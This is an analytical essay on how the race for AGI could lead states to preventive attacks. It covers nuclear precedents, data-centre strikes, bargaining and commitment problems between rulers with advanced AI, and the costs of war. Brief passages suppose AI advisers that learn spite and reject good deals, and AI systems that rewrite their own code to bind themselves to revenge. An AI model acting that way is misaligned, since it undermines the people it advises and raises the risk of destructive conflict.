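Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would lead a state to use force over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the final version of their study: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The fourth variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands without fighting.

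On this account, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to build it will stay ahead. They must also believe that force can prevent a rival from gaining that lead without starting a general war that would ruin them anyway. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging country can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

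An attack is attractive only to leaders who hold several such beliefs at once, which fits the finding that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. If leaders had a 50% chance of holding each of four necessary beliefs, independently of the others, they would hold all four about 6% of the time. But the beliefs are probably not independent. A president convinced that AGI means total victory may also be quick to believe that the rival intends to use it. Clark concludes from the study that informing leaders about the power of AI could make an attack more likely.

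Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for preventive action and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Their four variables suggest some reasons for this. Before AGI exists, a state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against a rival that may be at least as strong. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do. It may also have better intelligence about its rival's data centres and better weapons to use against them, so it could expect to lose less in an attack and be more likely to succeed.

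The yearly example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a state with the only AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but only 50% from next year, when its rival will have AGI too. It gains by attacking if the war's damage to each side would be less than about 20 times the value of the yearly prize. Now suppose a state without AGI has a 50% chance of winning this year, and believes there is a 15% chance that its rival will leave it helpless next year. It gains by attacking only if the damage to each side would be less than about 4 times the value of the yearly prize. If nuclear retaliation would do much more damage than either amount, neither state attacks.

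A monopolist also has alternatives to war. It could restrict chip exports, offer its rival a share of the benefits or use its own AI to move further ahead. If its advantage were large enough, it might disable the rival's computers so quickly that no war followed. Such an attack could leave the world with one ruler instead of several, even if it killed few people. The working paper's abstract compares the likelihood of preventive war, but the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the likelihood of preventive attacks, a broader term that covers this case.

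### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, though some people wanted to. In 1950 the Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week. President Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in a policy paper that year, partly because they doubted that atomic bombing alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

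In mid-1947 the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe. American leaders also did not know how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most probable date for it was mid-1953. A leader in AI could be surprised in the same way and lose its monopoly before deciding whether to fight for it.

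This case shows that a state can have the only copies of a revolutionary weapon, face a hostile rival and still decide that war is not worth it, but one case cannot show that monopolists rarely attack. The comparison is less reassuring if a monopoly on superintelligence would offer a quick and certain victory, which a dozen bombs did not.

There are more cases of states trying to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons. Governments have used force against the nuclear programmes of at least four countries:

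| Country | Main attacks |
|---|---|
| Germany | Allied sabotage and bombing of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1943 |
| Iraq | Iran in 1980, Israel in 1981, the United States and its allies in 1991 |
| Iran | Iraq during the war of the 1980s, Israel and the United States in 2025 |
| Syria | Israel in 2007 |

None of the four had nuclear weapons at the time, and none is known to have built one since. Ten other countries have built nuclear weapons, and no government is known to have bombed any of their programmes before the first weapon was ready, though several considered it. The United States studied an attack on China's programme in the early 1960s and on North Korea's in 1994. In 1969 Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but China already had the bomb by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

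Counting four nuclear weapons programmes attacked and ten left alone gives a rate of 29%, which is too high because the ten include only programmes that succeeded. The count omits those that governments gave up without being attacked, as Sweden did. The choice of targets is more informative than the rate. Outside the Second World War, attackers chose countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and had no nuclear-armed ally willing to do so for them. This is some evidence against a strike on Chinese or American data centres. Five factions without nuclear weapons would be in a position more like that of Iraq and Syria, and could expect less restraint.

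An attack may also fail to solve the attacker's problem. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret nuclear programme, which ended only with the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. Syria, however, did not rebuild after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips, but the victim would keep its researchers and probably have copies of its models elsewhere, so it could start again once it had new chips.

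The risk of a preventive attack could nevertheless be higher with AI than nuclear history suggests. A country's first bombs help it deter an invasion but don't let it disarm everyone else, so its rivals could tolerate them. If rivals expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, they would have a much stronger reason to attack than they ever had over a bomb.

### Data centres as targets in 2026

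In an August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommended preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China developed it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's discussion of what a state that was behind in AI could do. Such a state might sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, or it could bomb the data centres with conventional weapons.

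Stokes was asking for plans, not an attack, and he acknowledged that strikes could lead to a full-scale war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, responded that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Hu wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in Asia and against targets in the United States. He said his aim was to deter an attack. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, which was then preparing for its first formal talks with the United States on AI safety. But if Chinese leaders think as he does, an American president could not count on keeping such a strike limited.

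By then, a government had bombed large commercial data centres. In March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones against American data centres in the Gulf. The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) that an Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later.

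Amazon divides each region's data centres into separate zones so that one failure does not spread to the rest. In the United Arab Emirates, it permanently lost the data held in one of its three zones and nowhere else. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the attacks in Bahrain damaged several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. Iran claimed a further strike there with cruise missiles in July, according to *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026), so the drones may not have caused all of the damage.

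These attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for at least six months, the delay Delaney's estimate requires. They are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war over AI. Iran was already under attack and was retaliating, not trying to stop a rival from reaching AGI. The sites were also close to Iran and far from the United States. China would have to reach data centres on the American mainland and hit enough of them to slow the whole country's progress.

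War games with human players could give some idea of how officials would weigh these risks. In a series of RAND exercises, players act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend an American response to a development in AI. Each exercise combines an immediate crisis with a sign that AI is about to transform the world. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one version, called Two Moonshots. The exercises can show which options officials favor and which they overlook, but they simulate only one government's deliberations.

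*Red Kraken*, an exercise by another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), did include an opponent. Members of two congressional committees played the United States in a crisis set in 2027, against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The players had political experience, but an agent trained on past operations may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they thought their country's survival was at stake.

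In September 2026 the United States was only months ahead of China in frontier AI models, according to the research group Epoch AI. Stokes warns that a surprise breakthrough could still let China reach AGI first.

A lead of this size both raises and lowers the danger of attack. It makes sabotage more useful to China, since delaying American AI by six months might erase much of the gap. But a country only months behind can also hope to catch up without fighting. That hope would fade if American AI began to improve itself so fast that China fell further behind each month.

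## Promises and threats between rivals with advanced AI

A ruler who fears falling behind would have less reason to attack if the rival in the lead were able to make a promise it could not break. Very capable AI might make such promises possible even without a common authority to enforce them. But the same ability would also let rulers make binding threats.

### The case for expecting capable rivals to settle

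Optimists argue that capable rivals would settle rather than fight. In their view, war wastes resources, so there is almost always a deal that both rulers prefer, and superintelligent advisers would tell the rulers so. AI would also give rulers new ways to commit to a deal, so neither would have to fear that the other would break it.

War wastes resources, and rulers who would rather fight anyway, for glory or out of spite, are probably rare. But Clifton and colleagues point out that AI training could make spite more common. If developers reward systems for outperforming their opponents, the systems may learn to accept losses to hurt a rival. A ruler who relied on such systems for advice might turn down deals worth taking.

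Advisers who know a deal is possible may also recommend holding out for a better one. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared humans, language models and specially built statistical agents in trading games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive offers. Rulers who bargained this way would risk more than a lost trade, because a rejected ultimatum could lead to war.

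AI could give rulers new ways to commit to promises and threats. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an AI could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival was satisfied about how the AI would act. Two AI systems could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which some writers call a value handshake. Copies might also solve the problem of the secret cyber weapon by examining each other inside a sealed computer and reporting only each side's chance of winning. The rulers could then divide the prize without learning each other's secrets.

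These methods suit AI systems that make promises about their own behaviour. Human rulers are harder to bind, because nobody can inspect a copy of them, and an AI that always obeys its ruler cannot hold that ruler to a treaty. To make a binding promise, a ruler would have to hand weapons to a system that would refuse some later orders. Many rulers would hesitate, because the system might also refuse an order their survival depended on.

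A written contract would not make rival rulers' promises credible either. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats promises between AI agents as cheap talk, meaning statements an agent can make without giving anything up, partly because people can start and stop agents at will. An outside authority can read a contract to learn what the agents agreed and then step in, but rival rulers have no such authority above them.

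The methods may also come too late. Clifton and colleagues note that early AI systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. A ruler who stopped to build a more transparent system might fall behind one who did not. Even much later, the only way to learn how willing a vast civilisation was to fight might be to simulate it, which would take a lot of resources.

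In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but finds the usual arguments for this weak. One is that war leaves everyone worse off. Rulers can know this and still risk war for a better deal, as in the earlier example of the low offer.

### Promises that must survive a victory

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling". They assume only that rivals may fear AI will bring such an advantage, not that it will.

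One difficulty is the "power-shift problem." A penalty that would restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state dominant. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Its voters might not punish it either if it gained by breaking a promise to an adversary.

The other difficulty is that intentions change (the type-shift problem). A new government may be more aggressive than the one that made the promise, and the prospect of dominance may change the minds of people already in office. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so officials' past behaviour is weak evidence of how they would use it.

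Their signalling game makes both problems precise. State A will soon have a decisive advantage, and B must decide whether to attack first. In this example, which uses invented figures, each side loses 30 if they fight now. If B waits and A overpowers it, B loses 100, while an aggressive A gains 200 and a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves B alone, both get 0. Without a promise from A, B does better by attacking if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that A is aggressive.

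Suppose A promises restraint and accepts a penalty for breaking the promise. With a penalty of 200 or more, even an aggressive A keeps its word, and B has no reason to attack. With a penalty of 150, an aggressive A breaks its word and still gains 50, so B has as much to fear as before. Even a penalty of 250 would fail if economic growth raised the value of dominance to 2,000 by the time A could achieve it. If B foresees this, it may attack now.

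A could instead try to prove its good intentions by spending money immediately. This fails in the game because an aggressive A would be willing to match anything a restrained A would spend. A restrained A would pay at most 30 to avoid war, since that is what it would lose in one. An aggressive A would pay up to 230, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to gain 200 later.

To model changing intentions, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A may turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then attacks if the chance of this is greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled, which here is 30%. If B's loss from war were 90 instead of 30, it would tolerate a 90% chance. A penalty of 200 would still deter an A that turned aggressive and valued dominance at 200, although Patell and Guest present such a change as a way for even a sufficient penalty to fail.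 The limit on the chance B will tolerate matters when the penalty is too small, or when A comes to want dominance more than anyone expected.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three speculative devices that might make restraint more believable. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that A forfeits if it attacks. For example, A might house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if A attacked.

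For this to prevent a war, the host must notice the attack and act before A can take the chips back by force. The chips must also be worth more to A than dominance, even after A has become rich enough to replace them. Patell and Guest suggest that A could deposit prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more abundant, but the threat of losing them is unlikely to deter a ruler who is ready to destroy a rival. Chips would be a better deposit if A needed those particular chips to win, because A would lose its advantage if it lost them.

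Another device is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. If all of A's weapons were active shields, A could not attack B first, however much it wanted to. Restraining A would not require a penalty greater than its gains from conquest, and neither side would gain by striking first.

But B would have to be sure that the weapons had this limit and that A had no others without it. Inspections thorough enough to settle this might also show B how to attack, as Coe and Vaynman argued about arms control. The weapons would also have to recognise an attack, even though A would have a reason to fake one and B would have a reason to hide one. A simpler rule, such as requiring missiles to shut themselves down in the rival's airspace, would be easier to enforce. But it would not stop a cyberattack, and A's AI could go on to design new weapons without the limit.

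The remaining device is automatic degradation, which damages A's assets if A strikes first. For example, a switch could cut the power to A's military data centres if sensors detected an attack by A. This deals with the power-shift problem better than a fixed deposit does, because A would lose the systems that made it dominant, so the penalty would grow with its advantage.

The switch would work only if it acted before A had won, and if A could neither disable it nor build data centres without one. B would also have to be unable to forge evidence of an attack, or it could switch off A's defences and then strike. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent, since a complaint could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But powerful states were ready to enforce those sanctions, and nobody could enforce a penalty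 against a state with a decisive advantage.

None of these devices would be likely to reassure B if it were certain that A was hostile and would become dominant. Patell and Guest accept this, but doubt that any real government would be so certain. Suppose B sees a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A will get it if so, and a 70% chance that A would then use it to trample B. The combined chance is 34%, just above the 30% at which B attacks. If A's promises and devices reduced the last of the three chances to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 29% and B would wait. Imperfect devices could therefore prevent a war, and they might only need to work until B caught up.

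### When both sides commit first

War could still happen even if AI made commitments completely reliable. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers two AI systems, Alice and Bob, who have no private information and whose commitments are fully credible. These assumptions remove the obstacles to a deal that Fearon thought most important. Before bargaining, each system can restrict how it will behave, learn about the other's restrictions or refuse to learn about them. If Alice ends up bound to demand 50% of what is in dispute and Bob 70%, no deal is possible, and each does what it said it would do if the talks failed, which could mean going to war.

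A simple demand game shows how two sensible rulers could get into this position. Each ruler binds its AI negotiators and weapons to demand either 40% or 60% of a prize worth 1, before seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40%, they split the rest equally. If both demand 60%, they fight, and the war is worth 0.2 to each.

| | B demands 40% | B demands 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40%** | 0.5 each | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 |
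| **A demands 60%** | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | War, worth 0.2 to each |

If q is the chance that B demands 60%, A gets 0.6 − 0.4q on average by demanding 60% and 0.5 − 0.1q by demanding 40%. A does better by demanding 60% if q is below one third. If each ruler thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will demand 60%, both demand it and war is certain. Each ruler's choice is reasonable given their beliefs, but both underestimated how likely the other was to demand 60%.

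The rulers would be more cautious if war were more destructive. If war were worth −2 to each, A would demand 60% only if it thought B was less than 4% likely to do the same. But a ruler who feels sure that its rival will be cautious has a reason to demand more, so war could still break out even if it would be terrible for both.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60%, and because commitments take time to verify, neither learns of the other's until it is too late. One side could avoid this by waiting to see the other's demand before choosing its own, but it may not want to, since a rival that knows it will wait has a reason to demand more (DiGiovanni, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, 2026).

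In the demand game, suppose A could demand any share. If B waits to see A's demand, A can demand 79%, and B will accept the remaining 21% because war is worth only 20% to it. If B instead demands 60% without seeing A's demand, it gets 60% if the two demands are compatible and 20% from war if they are not. Demanding 60% is better for B if it thinks there is even a 3% chance that the demands are compatible. A ruler who expects waiting to yield almost nothing more than war would may therefore prefer a gamble that will probably end in war.

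B could instead promise to back down if the demands clashed, but A would then have the same reason to demand more. The rulers also can't count on their AI advisers to think alike. Two AI systems might share a theory of rational choice and still start from different evidence, or notice different things about the situation. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé and colleagues, argues that agents of any ability may fail to think alike, because there may be no single rational way to act. Past deals may also be a poor guide, since they probably involved lower stakes and a rival whose beliefs about how others behave have since changed.

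Talking could solve this, as Fearon expected of coordination problems, if the rulers only needed to find an arrangement that suited them both. Talking is much less likely to help when each ruler wants to commit first and has a reason not to listen. Reputation might still restrain them, because a ruler known for locking in high demands would be a bad partner in later deals. DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation because only two agents interact at a time.

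### Racing to commit

The advantage of committing first could lead rulers to commit before they have thought properly. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts as bullying any demand for more than it would concede under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

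The gap between two such standards can be small. Suppose war would leave both sides with nothing, A values a share in proportion to its size, and B values a share at the square root of its size. The Nash solution gives A about 67% of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 67%, and B has committed to fight rather than give A more than 62%, they destroy everything over 5% of the prize, though each thinks it is only defending itself.

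Kokotajlo does not claim that such disasters are the most likely outcome, and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. But an AI could bind itself to something like lifelong revenge by changing its code, which people cannot do at will. A human ruler could come close by programming an army to take revenge. The AI might also be harder to retaliate against than a person and care less about its reputation.

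*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) replies that neither side needs to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes if it commits before looking at the other's commitment. Each can also choose a punishment proportional to the disagreement. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

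This rule works well only if the demands are nearly compatible. If each side demanded 60%, each would end up with 20%, and if each demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. Armies may also be unable to destroy exactly the amount the rule requires. The essay's author later found a more basic flaw. A ruler may gain by making an exception for a rival who committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. If enough rulers make this exception, extreme demands become advantageous again.

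### Extortion

Incompatible demands can cause a war between rulers who only want what they consider fair. Extortion starts when a ruler threatens harm solely to get a concession. Suppose A threatens to destroy something B values at 0.5 unless B hands over 0.2, and A would lose 0.1 by destroying it. If B refuses, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so B can normally ignore it.

This changes if A can program its weapons to carry out the threat automatically. Making the threat then benefits A on average if the chance that B gives in is more than one third. If half of all rulers would give in and A cannot tell which, A expects to gain 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so it makes the threat. Half the time B refuses and the weapons carry out the threat, so the ability to commit has raised the chance of destruction from 0 to 50%. Clifton and colleagues warn that destruction could become more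 likely in this way as commitments become more credible, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eventually remove some other causes of war.

B could adopt a publicly known policy of never giving in to threats, so that nobody would gain by threatening B. But in a debate about the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda, one participant objected that the other side may have committed to its threat earlier, when it expected B to have a different policy. B would then suffer the threatened harm, even though making the threat had been a mistake.

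AI systems that can simulate each other would not necessarily be safer. According to research reviewed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. For instance, an extortionist that could simulate its target could look for the threat most likely to make the target give in.

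### Making clashes less destructive

Some researchers try to reduce the damage from a clash without deciding who should have backed down. They look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how two sides bargain that leave both better off, whatever each would otherwise have done.

One example is a surrogate goal, an extra aim that a ruler gives an AI so that rivals will threaten that instead of something the ruler cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a rival who threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising. If the victim's AI cares as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. The threat is as likely to work as before, but carrying it out wouldn't harm the victim.

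Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test four ways of giving language models this surrogate goal. Just instructing the models worked poorly. Training a model to respond to threats against the surrogate goal as it would to ordinary threats worked much better, as did having it translate the surrogate threat into an ordinary one before deciding. The translation method also had the fewest side effects. This is early evidence, partly from an old model, GPT-3.5, and the scenarios had much lower stakes than a war. The rival must also believe that the AI has the surrogate goal. A ruler might struggle to convince an enemy that the ruler's AI would give up as much territory to save a pile of the enemy's money as to save the ruler's own cities.

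*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a more general method. In its game of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The method replaces this game with one on paper, in which each player writes "dare" or "swerve" and binding commitments turn the answers into real actions and payments. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 42% chance of a real crash and otherwise makes them both swerve, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

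The other results improve too. If both players write "swerve", they get 4 each, and if only one does, that player gets 3 and the other still gets 5. The extra value comes from agreeing to an outcome worth 8 in total, which the players would not reach by themselves, and dividing it through payments. In both the original game and the written one, a player should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six, so the players have no reason to act differently. Neither has to admit that it would have lost the original game. But whoever does badly in the written game must still be unable to break the agreement, so rulers who cannot trust each other to accept the result of a lottery for the prize cannot use this method either.

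Reducing only the harm from a clash could leave both rulers worse off. In the demand game, suppose they agreed that if both demanded 60%, each would get 0.4 instead of the 0.2 they would get from war. Demanding 60% would then never be worse than demanding 40%, so both would demand 60% every time and get 0.4. Without the agreement, if each demanded 60% a third of the time, the chance of war would be 11%, but each would get about 0.47 on average. CLR recognises this danger and expects rulers to accept such arrangements only if the arrangements do not encourage higher demands. It regards the exact condition as an open question.

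CLR thinks that capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. In April 2026, CLR's researchers found that then-current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

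A surrogate threat can replace destruction meant to punish, but not destruction meant to disarm. An extortionist may be willing to threaten to burn its own money instead of harming its target. But a ruler who fears that a rival will soon be stronger wants to destroy the rival's weapons or data centres, and burning money would leave those intact.

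## How much of the future's value a war could destroy

A war's death toll is a poor guide to how much of the future's value it destroys. A war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but the long-term future might lose very little of its value if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries and then settled space as they would have done anyway. A much smaller war could destroy far more of that value if it put a tyrant in charge of everything for ever.

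If the future's value is proportional to the number of people who will live, delaying space settlement loses far less than preventing it forever. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* cites an estimate that each century of delay in settling our galactic supercluster prevents at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so most of the potential would remain. Bostrom estimates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On that scale, a war that set civilisation back by 1,000 years would destroy about a millionth of the future's value. People who think that those already alive matter most would reject this way of counting.

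A war does lasting damage on the linear measure if it leaves no civilisation able to recover, uses up irreplaceable resources, fills part of the future with suffering, or puts a worse ruler or an AI that nobody controls in power.

### Famine after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war could kill more people through hunger than through explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight, and the cold would last for about a decade. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites projections by Xia and colleagues, from 2022, that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people could lack sufficient food two years after a war. The range depends mainly on how much soot the fires produce:

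| Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The two smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, while the largest includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several of their allies or neighbours. In the largest, the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. The projections assume that countries stop trading food and feed livestock half as much grain as usual. If people ate all the grain usually fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally worldwide, everyone would have enough even after the 500-weapon war. Even after the largest war, about a billion people would still have food. Damage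 to the ozone layer would cause more skin cancer, but *Impacts of Nuclear War* estimates only tens of thousands of deaths from it.

Estimating the amount of soot is the most disputed step. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* compares two estimates for the same war of 100 small weapons, 5 million tonnes and 0.2 million tonnes. If the estimate for the largest war in the table were also 25 times too high, that war would produce about 6 million tonnes, little more than the smallest war in the table. The disagreement is partly about moisture. The model behind the low estimate used dry smoke, but water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which lifts the smoke higher. Other critics think the high estimates are too high by a factor of about 190. A reply in *Nuclear winter scepticism* gets 150 by averaging the critics' inputs differently, and then disputes several of those inputs.

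University scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement. He may be right, but this does not settle how high the smoke would rise. The National Academies, in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the reaction of food markets, and did not choose a side. They also thought that a country would probably use about half of its arsenal. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the largest war in the table. They did no modelling of their own and left out radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

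Some scientists who expect severe cooling believe it should deter even an attacker who fears no retaliation, because the attacker's own people would starve. They call this self-assured destruction. It would be a weaker deterrent to a ruler whose soldiers and workers were machines and who had stored enough food for a small circle of friends.

### Extinction and recovery

A war could kill billions of people and still leave many survivors. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer and other RAND researchers think nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction and consider pandemics a bigger threat. People live on every continent, and some places, such as Australia and New Zealand, would probably keep growing food after a large nuclear war.

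In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median chance of 8% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.55% that they would cause extinction. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 4% and 0.07%. Dividing the second median by the first is a rough method, but it suggests that the specialists saw about a 7% chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the other forecasters about 2%.

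Rulers with advanced AI might have worse weapons than these forecasters had in mind. An engineered pathogen can spread to places that no missile would target, and a ruler whose workforce was immune to disease might be less afraid of using one. The ruler would still need to protect any humans he or she cared about, which is a reason to develop vaccines and shelters before using the weapon, and others might copy those defences.

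The chance that survivors would never recover is harder to estimate. Europe lost at least a third of its people to the Black Death and recovered, but the plague left its buildings and farmland intact. After a nuclear war, survivors in undamaged countries would still have most of the world's technical knowledge, and perhaps working AI systems. But a second war could interrupt the recovery, and survivors would have fewer easily mined fuels than people had in 1800. If a war had a 5% chance of ending civilisation for good, and the future would otherwise be worth 40% as much as the best possible future, this danger would lower the future's expected value by two percentage points.

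### Waste in a race for space

Fighting also destroys factories and power stations, but an automated economy might replace them quickly. If the economy doubled in size every year, a war that destroyed 90% of it would set it back a little over three years. On a linear view, where value is proportional to the resources available, a bigger danger is that rulers will use up the matter and energy of whole star systems while competing for them.

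*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) shows how this could happen without any fighting. In Hanson's model, colonists send out "seeds", ships that can each start a new colony. A seed that finds an unoccupied star system builds up resources there and then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights at the frontier, so each system goes to whoever arrives first.

Suppose each colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, so the average colony founds N/A new ones. If this is more than 1, some colonists can launch earlier or fly further and still found enough colonies to replace their own. They leave fewer successful descendants, but those descendants get ahead of everyone else. This continues until N/A falls to 1, when any faster group would die out. A colony at the front of the wave might therefore use up its resources to launch a million seeds, of which only one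 survives.

Colonists would also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If one plain seed in a trillion survived the journey, doubling its ability to penetrate dust would raise that to one in a million, and doubling it again would raise it to one in a thousand. Few colonists would stay behind the frontier, and those who did would be in a hurry to catch up, so they would leave large amounts of resources unused.

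Hanson's result depends on colonists having varied aims, being free to act on them, and having enough time for the fastest to dominate. It would not apply if a few rulers agreed on borders before leaving and could hold their descendants to the agreement. Forethought expects rulers to demand similar commitments.

The waste in a shorter race depends on how much the rulers own when it starts. Suppose two rulers each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each keeps what it does not spend and wins a share of the new galaxy in proportion to its spending. In equilibrium, each spends a quarter of a galaxy and they split the new one equally. They end up with 1.5 galaxies between them, but could have had 2 if they had agreed to split the new one at the start. If they are competing for 1,000 galaxies, each spends everything it has, but together they use up only one galaxy out of 1,001. The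 loss is large again if they spend what they win on the next race, as Hanson's colonists do.

Using more energy to travel faster also has diminishing returns. Accelerating a ship to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, but on a journey of a million light years, the faster ship arrives only about 9,000 years earlier. That lead is worth the energy if the first to arrive keeps everything, but otherwise matters little. These diminishing returns don't rule out a wasteful race, because a ruler might do better by sending more ships or armed escorts instead.

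### Attack and defence across space

If attackers usually lose in space, rulers will tend to keep what they settle. Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each side can use the energy of its whole galaxy and has already invented every useful technology. An attacker could combine the light of its stars into a laser of 10³⁵ watts, which could blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. (Millidge says 10 microseconds, but that does not follow from the power he gives.)

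The laser would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to aim it using information that was 5 million years out of date by the time it hit. It could destroy targets near stars, whose paths are predictable, but would almost always miss habitats that changed course at random. A missile could steer towards a moving target, but at 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the first sign of its launch. The defender would only have to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, which would reveal its position for thousands of years.

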